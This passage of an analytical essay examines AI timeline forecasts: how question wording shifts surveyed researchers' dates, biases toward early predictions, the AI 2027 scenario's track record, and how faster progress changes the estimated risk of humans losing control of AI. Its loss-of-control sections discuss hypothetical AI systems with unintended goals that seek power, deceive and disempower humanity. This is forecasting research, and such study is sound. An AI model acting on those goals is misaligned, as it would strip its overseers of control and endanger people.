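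An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. Something similar has happened in all four surveys:

| Year of survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
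| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The last row is from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. About 10% of the people it invited replied. The sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts found its participants.

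Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. One difference is that only the group asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The other group may have allowed for wars and other disasters. But Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, puts the 2023 forecast for occupations at only 20% by 2051, when the forecast for tasks had passed 50%. For disruption alone to explain this, researchers would have to see at least a 60% chance of a disaster delaying automation past 2051.

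Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest other reasons in the preprint of the same study. Respondents may have pictured physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks, or they may have thought about adoption despite the instructions. The group asked about occupations had also just forecast dates for four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and named a job they expected to be among the last to become automatable.

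Adamczewski looked at 20 papers that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the date for tasks, and none gave only the date for occupations. He recommends combining the answers to both questions, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The combined forecast is harder to quote selectively, but it doesn't explain why the two questions get different answers.

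### Asking for a year or for a probability

Grace and colleagues also divided the researchers at random in another way. Half of them gave the number of years until they would see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of each development. The other half read three periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, and gave the chance that it would happen within each. Someone with a settled view should give matching answers to both versions. These were the median answers in 2023, from Adamczewski's analysis:

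| What researchers had to give | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

When the question was about tasks, researchers who gave years put the 50% point 20 years away, and those who gave probabilities put it 40 years away. Grace and colleagues combined the answers differently and got 17 and 34 years, again a twofold difference.

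The same thing happened with individual jobs. When researchers were asked for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of being able to replace retail salespeople, about 85% answered 2043 or earlier. But when other researchers were asked how likely this was by 2043, their median answer was only 50%.

Nobody knows which version produces more accurate forecasts. The periods mentioned in the question may have influenced the AI researchers' answers, since reading "40 years" can make 40 years seem a reasonable time to wait. An experiment could test this by offering one group 5, 10 and 20 years and another group 20, 40 and 80. Schonger and Sele's students also seemed to expect faster growth when they had to say how long it would take to reach a given level than when they had to say what level it would reach by a given time, although they knew the growth rate and the AI researchers had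 to assume one.

The researchers' 2022 forecasts for milestones such as winning at poker turned out to be much too late, but those forecasts combined answers to both versions of the question. They would have been less late if everyone had been asked for years.

Grace and colleagues also estimated a date indirectly. They asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it, then assumed that progress would continue at the same rate. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years that researchers forecast for machines to do every task and far from the 93 years forecast for every occupation. But machines can't do every task until they reach human level in the slowest area, and half of the projections were longer than 19 years, so 19 years is probably too short even if every researcher judged their own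 area correctly.

### Percentages and odds

A change of wording can have a much larger effect on very small probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. When they answered with a percentage, the median was 5%, or 1 in 20. When they answered with odds of "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was about 1 in 15 million. The first answer is about 750,000 times the second. Grace and colleagues mention a similar gap, of nearly a million times, in college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI.

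The institute changed two things at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed. People who answer in percentages tend to choose whole numbers, and may think of 1% as tiny. People who have just read about lightning strikes may assume the right answer is of a similar size. Most respondents had probably never thought about the number before. If so, neither median is good evidence of what the public believes.

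AI researchers' answers about extinction have been more stable. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked about extremely bad outcomes from AI in four ways, and the medians were all 5% or 10%. But none of the four versions included examples of unlikely events, so the survey doesn't show whether such examples would affect researchers' answers as strongly as they affected the public's. Researchers may be less affected because they are more used to numbers.

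### When "slow" is already fast

The answer options in a survey can also make people appear to expect faster progress than they do. In the first survey for *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the Forecasting Research Institute described what AI would be able to do by the end of 2030 under scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress.

Even the slow scenario, which had the least progress of any, included substantial advances. AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and could plan and book a week's family holiday as well as a good travel agent. It could make a three-minute song as good as a record label's, and robots in some homes could make coffee and load the dishwasher. In the rapid scenario, AI could write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and outcompete any human software engineer.

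Critics said that calling so much progress "slow" would lead panellists to expect more progress. One of the researchers who ran the panel replied that panellists only had to choose the scenario that matched best, so "slow" also covered anything slower. He added that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived, and that other questions in the survey allowed very low forecasts. These replies are reasonable, but they don't show that the label had no effect. The institute could measure the effect by offering a randomly chosen half of the panel a fourth scenario, in which AI barely improves after 2025.

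The critics also found that the institute had at first wrongly presented the results as the probability that each scenario would happen. Panellists had instead predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. The average expert predicted 28% for the slow scenario and 23% for the rapid one.

Suppose Dana is certain that progress will be between slow and moderate, and that 28% of the panel will call it slow. Emil thinks there is a 28% chance that AI will stagnate and everyone on the panel will call progress slow, and a 72% chance that nobody will. They expect quite different futures, but both might answer 28%, because that is the average share of the panel each expects to choose "slow".

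The institute accepted the criticism and changed the wording. According to a comment on its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, the report now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. This is still a forecast, but we can't convert it into a probability that rapid progress will happen by 2030.

### Does listing the parts explain it?

Psychologists call it a framing effect when the wording of a choice or question changes people's answers even though the facts are the same. For example, shoppers may prefer mince labelled "75% lean" to the same mince labelled "25% fat". The gap between giving years and giving probabilities is a framing effect, but the gap between tasks and occupations is one only if the two questions describe the same event. Calling a gap a framing effect doesn't explain why one wording leads to later dates than another.

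According to support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, people judge an event more likely when someone lists the ways it could happen. For example, they may think a fatal accident more likely if the question mentions car crashes, falls and drownings, because the list reminds them of possibilities they would have overlooked.

Support theory can also explain why, in the survey of AI researchers, those asked about occupations gave a much later date for full automation. They had first considered several specific jobs, and full automation requires machines to master every job. Surgeons might be irreplaceable, or retail salespeople, or whichever job the respondent had just named as one of the last to go. Considering these jobs would remind people of ways that full automation could fail to happen, so the theory predicts a later date. The result seems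 to contradict the theory only if the jobs are taken as ways that full automation could happen, which should have made it seem more likely and brought the date forward.

That fits the result, but it doesn't prove that the list caused it, because the two groups also read different definitions and different assumptions about science. To find out, AI Impacts could ask everyone the question about occupations and have a random half forecast the individual jobs first.

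The questions about extinction provide another test, which concerns loss of control directly. In 2023 some researchers gave the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Others gave the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause such an outcome. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. But 51% of those asked about losing control gave it at least a 10% chance, compared with 47% of those asked about AI advances in general. Support theory predicts a mistake like this, since naming a cause makes it easier to think of. But the difference is small, and chance alone would produce one at least as large about one time in ten.

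Support theory can't explain why people give later dates when they answer with probabilities, or why they give lower estimates of extinction when they answer with odds, because neither change in wording adds any new ways for the event to happen. The numbers in the question are a more likely cause of both effects.

### How large a gap needs another explanation

In the 2023 survey, researchers who gave probabilities expected machines to take twice as long to master every task as researchers who gave years. Changing "tasks" to "occupations" roughly quadrupled the waiting time, from 24 years to 93. In the 2024 survey, it again roughly quadrupled, from 18 years to 74. If two groups answered differently worded questions, and one expects advanced AI in 10 years and the other in 40, we don't need a bias to explain the difference. (These ratios come from questions about distant and very general milestones.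 The effect may be smaller for something as definite as a test score next year.)

In 2023, the median forecast on Metaculus put general AI in 2039, eight years before the AI researchers' date for AI that could do every task. Almost the whole gap disappears when only the researchers who answered in years are counted, because they put the 50% point 17 years away, in 2040. The two forecasts also defined advanced AI differently, so the gap doesn't necessarily show that the researchers were slow to recognise how fast their field was moving.

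Much smaller gaps are informative if both groups answered the same question. In the 2023 survey, researchers who had done their undergraduate degrees in Asia expected machines to master every task 11 years sooner than other researchers did. Wording can't easily explain this gap, because the survey assigned versions of the question at random. The two groups disagreed, but this doesn't show which was biased, if either was.

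In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute also asked superforecasters and the public the same question about when AI would reliably complete eight-hour tasks, and the public expected to wait about five times as long as the superforecasters did. Unless the public understood the question differently, the gap must come from what the two groups knew or how they reasoned. Measuring AI by the length of the tasks it can complete is an unfamiliar idea, so a misunderstanding is quite possible. The institute could check by asking people to explain the question in their own words before they give a date.

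## Biases that make forecasts too early

When two groups forecast different dates, the group with the earlier date may be the biased one. Psychologists have documented biases that would make people expect AI too soon, and since the 1950s some AI researchers have predicted dates that turned out to be too early.

### Projects that run late

In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross tested whether people expect to finish projects sooner than they actually do. They asked 37 psychology students to predict when they would finish their theses. On average, the students expected to take 34 days, or 49 if everything went as badly as it could. They took about 56, and fewer than a third finished by the date they had predicted.

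Buehler and colleagues found that people planning a task think about the steps ahead and rarely about how long their earlier projects took. People who predicted when someone else would finish did not underestimate how long it would take. If the same is true of AI, the planning fallacy, which is the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, should mostly affect companies' forecasts of their own systems.

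Anthropic, for example, has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but says it is unlikely to come true and that it would have been better if Anthropic had also made intermediate predictions. Without them, outsiders can't easily tell that a project is running late until it misses its final date.

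Many AI forecasters aren't planning a project, so the planning fallacy may not apply to them. Someone who extends a trend in METR's data is already relying on the past record, which is the usual remedy for that fallacy.

### Stories with many steps

The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman tested it on 115 professional forecasters at a conference. They asked some how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations that year. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. That can't be right, because the suspension happens in every case where both happen. But the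 invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension, which made the suspension easier to believe.

A detailed scenario about AI can be convincing in the same way. Suppose someone predicts that by 2030 AI will do most programming, companies will hand most AI research over to it, research will speed up several times over, the resulting systems will have goals that nobody intended, and their developers won't find out in time. If each step has an 80% chance given the ones before, the chance that all five happen is about 33%. A reader who finds every step likely may conclude that the whole scenario is likely, even though it probably won't happen. The same calculation applies to timetables. If each of five steps has an 80% chance of being on time, there is only about a one-in-three chance that none is late.

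Multiplying the probabilities of each step can also make a scenario look less likely than it is. If the first step has an 80% chance of happening but makes each of the four later steps 95% likely, the whole scenario has a 65% chance. And if one step fails, the same outcome may still happen another way.

The best-known scenario of this kind is *AI 2027*, in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, recalls that they gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to one element, that AI systems would come to pursue for their own sake things that are useful for almost any goal, such as power. The exact story can't be more likely than that element. But AI research could speed up in 2027 whatever goals the systems have, so the date could be right even if this detail is wrong.

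Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe the scenario in *AI 2027* as one of many possible futures. They later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median forecasts were somewhat later. Readers who remember only the title will think the group expected superintelligence sooner than it did. No known experiment has tested whether reading the scenario changes the dates people predict.

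### Who gives early dates

Published forecasts can be too early even if no individual forecaster is biased, because people who expect AI soon have more reason to study it, answer surveys about it and write about it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 researchers expect human-level AI within ten years. If 30% of them answer a survey and only 10% of the others do, 60 of the 140 answers (43%) will come from people who expect it soon, although they are only 20% of the researchers.

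How much this matters in practice is uncertain. Grace and colleagues found no sign that it distorted their 2023 survey much. In 2015, AI Impacts compared surveys with public statements and thought the median date in the statements was probably earlier, but by less than a decade.

News coverage adds another round of selection, because journalists choose whom to quote. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes three people who fear a disaster within months or a year. The article says it chose some of the most alarmed and influential voices, and that even most people in AI safety think such extreme risks are more likely a few years away. It also calls them a small world. Two of the three people quoted, Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano, are married to each other, so their warnings are not two fully independent opinions.

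People may also have motives to predict early dates. When powerful AI seems close, safety research is easier to fund and an AI company looks like a better investment. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who warned of imminent AGI gave AI companies free publicity and helped make them more powerful.

A less obvious motive is the wish to matter. A mathematician and computer scientist who once planned to work on AI safety wrote online that their skills could already bring them money, respect and enjoyable work, but not the cosmic significance that preventing human extinction would have provided. They also thought that words such as "self-driving" had made them imagine software as more independent than it was, and that thinking in percentages had led them to overestimate the probability of unlikely disasters.

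This candid account concerns whether the danger is real, not when it will arrive. Recognising one's biases also doesn't guarantee a better estimate. The same writer went on to suggest that the chance of AI safety work being effective was below 10⁻⁵⁰, a number that would be very hard to defend for anything people do.

### A long record of early dates

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to 1950. More than a third predicted it would arrive about 15 to 25 years later. Experts' dates were much like amateurs', and the predictions that had already failed were much like those still open. If people say "about twenty years" in every decade, they are probably not basing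 their estimates on the progress they can see.

Predictions about particular jobs have failed too. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in diagnostic radiology. Hinton told the New York Times that year that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. A system that reads scans well can do only part of a radiologist's job, which also includes advising other doctors and talking to patients.

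In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla started its first small service in June 2025, with an employee in each car. Marcus points out that Waymo's cars could drive around Menlo Park, California, a decade before he wrote but had yet to drive through a winter in Buffalo. He thinks this is because the last part of a problem is always the hardest.

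A list of failed predictions can't show that people usually predict human-level AI too early, because until it arrives, the only predictions that can be proved wrong are those whose dates have passed. Even if half of all forecasters expect it too early and half too late, every error we can confirm before it arrives will be an early one.

Forecasts of events that have since happened have been both too early and too late. In 1957 Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within 10 years, but it took 40. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might be 100 years before a computer beat people at Go, but it took 19.

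One-year forecasts are also easier to judge fairly. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own one-year predictions, made from 2018 to 2025. It counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. The summary of this record gives no probabilities, so the misses don't necessarily mean the writers were too optimistic. If they thought each prediction was about as likely as not, they should have expected to get roughly half right.

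### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

People can overestimate AI even while they are using it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks on large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task, with equal odds. When AI was allowed, the programmers could use any tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

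| Effect of allowing AI | Change in time per task |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Forecast by the developers before the tasks | 24% less |
| Estimate by the developers afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

On average, a task that took 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but the developers believed afterwards that the task had taken 80 minutes with AI. The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain, but even a 2% slowdown is far from what anyone forecast.

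Becker and colleagues warn that the result applies to experts working on code they know well, and may not apply to other people or later models. For forecasting, the developers' mistake about their own speed matters more than the slowdown. If people can't tell whether a tool is speeding them up or slowing them down, their reports are weak evidence of how much AI is speeding up research, and forecasts based on those reports may be too early.

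METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and no longer found a slowdown. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time and the new ones 4% less, though both confidence intervals included no change. The true gains were probably larger, because selection kept out some of the tasks and developers expected to benefit most from AI. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take AI two hours and him twenty. Other developers refused to take part, partly because they didn't want to work without AI and partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

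METR has since tried giving everyone the same task. Each person had eight hours of their own working time to speed up a program that trains AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This pilot compared two AI models, so it doesn't measure how much faster people work with either model than without AI.

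### How AI 2027 is doing

Kokotajlo and Lifland grade their scenario, *AI 2027*, by comparing its pace with actual events. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that measurable quantities had progressed in 2025 at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario's final climb to superintelligence begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, it would begin after about 32 months, around the end of 2027.

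Scores on SWE-bench Verified were well below the scenario's prediction, at 74.5% in mid-2025 instead of 85%, and the AI Digest forecasters also overestimated scores on that benchmark. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than the scenario predicted. AI sped up software research less than predicted, mainly because the writers' starting estimate for early 2025, made before METR published its first trial, was too high. METR's 80% time horizon was almost exactly on pace with a typical run of the model behind the scenario, but at only 66% of the pace in the writers' published graph, which contained an error.

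The overall grade depends on how they combine the results. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so they averaged by category. Counting each prediction equally would have given a higher grade, 75%. They had some room to flatter themselves because they were grading their own work, but they chose the harsher method.

They raised their figure for the overall pace to about 75% in July. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave their latest range, roughly 70–90%, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. By the same arithmetic, the final climb would begin between March and October 2027. The scenario had China merging its AI projects under state control by mid-2026, which they counted as a miss.

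In November the same group concluded that one part of the scenario was running ahead of schedule. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) started from METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They calculated that AI's contribution alone made progress 1.7 times as fast, a level the scenario reaches five months later. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance. They all now expect that an AI company could probably replace all its human researchers in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development.

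That is a large revision to base on one report, and METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the forecasters are moving in the right direction and suspects that many are only now catching up with evidence they should have accepted months ago, but he worries that some are overreacting. He puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%.

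The scenario looks much less accurate when compared with real work. Naam estimates that the original version overstates the length of research task that AI can reliably do inside OpenAI and Google by a factor of more than 100. A hundredfold gap is between six and seven doublings, so if task length doubles every four months, AI's performance on real work would be a little over two years behind the scenario. The lag would be longer if that performance is improving more slowly, as Naam believes.

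### Early about the economy, late about the tests

A forecaster can be right about what AI will be able to do and wrong about what will change as a result. The commentator Richard Hanania thinks the prediction that AI would improve very fast was clearly correct. But he sees little sign so far that AI is transforming the world, as was also predicted, and asks where the growth and the job losses are.

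Gains in AI's output or test scores can overstate its usefulness at work. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* describes a Harvard study of more than 700 software companies. After the companies introduced AI agents, they produced 30% more lines of code, but the rate at which they completed tasks and major features didn't measurably change. Reviewing the code had become the bottleneck, and the average wait before a change was accepted rose by 49%. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's own index.

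So the same person can expect high benchmark scores too late and economic effects too early. But people also make the opposite mistakes. Planned Obsolescence graded predictions for 2025 that its author had registered in December 2024. They were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on AI companies' revenue. The author thought the mistakes had gone the other way in earlier years, but couldn't check without clear written predictions from those years.

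Failed predictions of early dates don't make predictions of later dates right. In the summer of 2025 Marcus wrote that timelines of two or three years didn't "even pass the sniff test", and that he was hard-pressed to find any field in which language models worked without human help. By October 2026, according to OpenAI, its agents were completing almost half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. Marcus's doubts about AGI may still prove justified, but he writes that even ten or twenty years is not a lot of time to prepare.

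## From faster capabilities to an earlier loss of control

People who warn that humans could lose control of AI sooner than expected often reason from the record of AI forecasts:

- Forecasters have expected AI capabilities later than they came.
- Today's forecasts contain the same error, so the next capabilities will also come early.
- Humans could lose control of AI soon after it gains certain capabilities.

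They conclude that a loss of control could come sooner than most people expect. This is a modest claim if "could" only means that it is possible. The stronger claim, that people underestimate the probability of losing control in the coming years, also requires that people haven't overestimated the chance that control will fail once AI is capable enough.

The evidence that forecasters underestimated AI progress comes mainly from mathematics and coding since 2021, and does not extend to robots. The abilities that matter most for a loss of control are narrower, such as breaking into computer systems, deceiving people and doing AI research. Forecasters underestimated progress on cybersecurity in 2025, but there is little record of forecasts about deception.

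Past errors are also evidence about today's forecasts only if forecasters haven't already corrected for them. Suppose Farah expected AI that could run a research laboratory by 2040, and after two years of surprises she moved her date to 2032. If she then reads that forecasters are usually late and moves it again, to 2029, she has counted the same surprises twice. Many forecasters have already moved their dates as Farah did, and some have since been too early as well as too late.

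The claim that humans could lose control soon after AI becomes capable is the hardest to test. Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, broke it into steps in 2021. *AI probability trees* summarises the probabilities he gave, each assuming that the steps before it have happened:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070 it becomes possible to build AI that can plan and that outperforms the best humans at advanced tasks | 65% |
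| People have incentives to build it | 80% |
| Building systems that share human aims is much harder than building ones that only seem to | 40% |
| Some systems with the wrong aims cause $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| Such systems permanently disempower humanity | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. If we become certain that the technology will arrive, it rises only to 8%, because four of the other five steps are also uncertain or unlikely. Carlsmith called the 5% "highly-unstable" in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. He raised it to more than 10% a year later, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*. Faster progress alone can't explain that change. Even if he had become certain of both the technology and the incentives, the product would have been just under 10%, so he must have become more pessimistic about at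 least one later step.

However, multiplying steps this way hides the effect of when the technology arrives. The later steps have forty years to happen by 2070 if it arrives in 2030, but only ten if it arrives in 2060.

### A risk for every year

A simple model makes the effect of time visible. Assume that humans can't lose control until AI is capable enough, and that afterwards they have the same chance h of losing it in every year. After n years, the chance that they have lost it is

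1 − (1 − h)^n.

By 2050, n is 10 if AI becomes capable enough at the start of 2040, and 20 if it does so in 2030.

| Yearly risk once AI is capable enough | Risk by 2050 if that happens in 2040 | Risk by 2050 if that happens in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 88% |
| 2% | 18% | 33% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2% |

Suppose Farah thinks the yearly risk of losing control of AI, once it is capable, is 2%, and Gustav thinks it is 0.1%. Both had expected capable AI in 2040 and now accept that it will come in 2030. Farah's risk by 2050 rises by 15 percentage points, and Gustav's rises by one. They made and corrected the same mistake about AI progress, but Gustav still has little reason to be alarmed.

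The correction also moves each person's estimate of when the chance of having lost control reaches 50% ten years earlier. At 2% a year, the risk takes 34 years to reach 50%, so Farah's date moves from 2074 to 2064. Gustav's moves from about 2733 to 2723, so only Farah's is within the lifetime of anyone alive today.

In the model, the yearly risk is the same whenever capable AI arrives, which may be wrong. Suppose ten more years of safety research would halve the risk from 2% a year to 1%. Humans would then have a 10% chance of losing control by 2050 if capable AI came in 2040, and a 33% chance if it came in 2030. The earlier arrival would more than triple the risk by 2050, because people would be exposed to it for ten more years and would be less prepared.

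### Agreeing about the date

Forecasters do combine short timelines with low estimates of the danger, and long timelines with high ones. Samotsvety (2022), a forecasting team, asked 11 of its members for the probability of transformative AI by 2100 and the probability that AI with the wrong aims would take over by then, assuming in both cases that no other catastrophe came first. The combined forecasts were 81% and 25%. Five of the 11 had not been heavily involved in the effective altruism movement before they joined the team. They gave transformative AI a higher probability, 86%, but gave a takeover only 14%.

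Individual Samotsvety members' estimates of a takeover ranged from 3% to 91.5%, even though most of them had read the same report by Carlsmith and discussed it together. The combined estimate of 25% doesn't show this disagreement, because Samotsvety dropped the highest and lowest answers before combining the rest.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the sources of such disagreements in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. They used language models to break speakers' arguments into premises, and two people checked a sample. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. Speakers on opposite sides disagreed mostly about what will happen and what causes what, and rarely about what AI can do today.

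For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy disagreed about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people can recover from failures. Even if LeCun accepted Yampolskiy's dates, he could still believe that people will develop countermeasures along the way, as they have with earlier technologies. Yampolskiy argues that people would get no second chance after an existential failure. Koçak and colleagues didn't judge which argument was better, and podcast guests may not give their full reasons.

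*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) points in the same direction. It asked eight skilled forecasters, mostly sceptical superforecasters, how much various events would change their probability of human extinction from AI by 2100. It then scored each question by how informative its answer was expected to be, as a percentage of the maximum possible. A question about whether AI would kill many people and the response would be ineffective scored 6.3%, compared with 0.14% for a popular question about when machines would match human intelligence.

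So these forecasters expected to learn about 45 times as much from the question about deaths and a failed response as from the one about human-level AI. Learning that capabilities were advancing faster than they had forecast would probably not have changed their views much. The experts in the study, who were already worried, gave more weight to advanced capabilities and to whether developers had succeeded in making AI share human aims. But McCaslin and colleagues call the difference between the groups weak evidence because the samples were so small.

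### Forecasts that link speed to harm

The ninth survey of the LEAP panel asked directly how the danger depends on the speed of progress. It ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results. The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. These are the median expert's probabilities that AI will cause one:

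| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures work out to a yearly risk between 2030 and 2050 of about 0.05% with slow progress and 0.2% with rapid progress. Both are closer to Gustav's view than to Farah's, although a catastrophe on this scale isn't the same as a loss of control. Humans could lose control of AI without a tenth of them dying within five years, and people could kill that many by using AI that still obeyed them as a weapon.

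The median expert apparently thinks slow progress reduces the danger as well as delaying it. With slow progress, the risk reaches 1% in 2050, twenty years later than with rapid progress. If slow progress only delayed the risk by twenty years, the risk by 2100 would be about 8%, but the median expert said 2%. Medians from separate questions don't have to fit together exactly, but this gap is large. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it gives policy and society less time to adapt.

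The fivefold difference may not be due to speed alone. Someone told to imagine rapid progress may also imagine fiercer competition between companies or weaker regulation, either of which could raise the risk however fast AI progresses.

The panel also estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of this by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought that, if it happens, there is a one-in-four chance it will come by 2031 and an even chance it will come by 2035. A constant risk of roughly 4% a year would produce dates much like the experts'.

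That is the clearest sign in the survey that the public expects less harm from AI than specialists do. Nobody knows yet whether the public is wrong. The forecasters most often expected cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure to cause such a disaster, so it could happen without any AI system escaping human control.

Soon after the release of GPT-5, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey on the links between capability, speed and harm. They asked eight people with experience of AI research or of forecasting AI, and ten superforecasters, how likely it was that AI progress would become three times as fast. This meant effective compute growing by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

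The groups moved closer together, with medians of 20.5% and 18%, when they imagined that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. They were still far apart on four extreme outcomes, including a halving or doubling of the world's energy use in one year and a greater risk of disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' medians for these outcomes were all above 18%, and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%.

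That gap remained even when both groups imagined a threefold or tenfold acceleration. They raised their probabilities by similar multiples, but tripling 0.5% gives only 1.5%. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and they expected AGI to transform energy use. The superforecasters were divided about whether it meant AGI, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent such extreme effects.

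The exact medians mean little because there were only 18 participants, some of whom disagreed by several orders of magnitude. But the pattern illustrates how people like Farah and Gustav could agree about capability, nearly agree on how it affects the speed of AI research, and still give very different answers about its effects on the world.

### Has anyone forecast the date?

Neither survey included a question about when humans will lose control of AI. The closest expert forecast still comes from the 2023 adversarial collaboration, in which the two groups' dates for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future were about 400 years apart. No known survey has collected year-by-year probabilities, from experts or the public, that humans will lose control of AI with no clear way to regain it.

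Forecasting sites have asked similar questions. Metaculus' *If there is an artificial intelligence catastrophe this century* (2019) asks forecasters to assume that a catastrophe will happen and predict its date. In the winter of 2024–25, the median forecast from 161 people was June 2036. They gave a one-in-four chance to dates before August 2029 and the same chance to dates after January 2051.

Those dates don't fit a low, constant yearly risk. If the yearly risk were 0.1% from 2030, a catastrophe this century would be about equally likely in any year, and the median date would be around 2065. A constant risk of 6% a year from 2025 would roughly match the forecast, but it would make a catastrophe by 2100 about 99% likely. These forecasters more likely think the danger will be greatest in the first years of powerful AI and then decline. We can't tell from the forecast how likely they think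 a catastrophe is, and it is nearly two years old.

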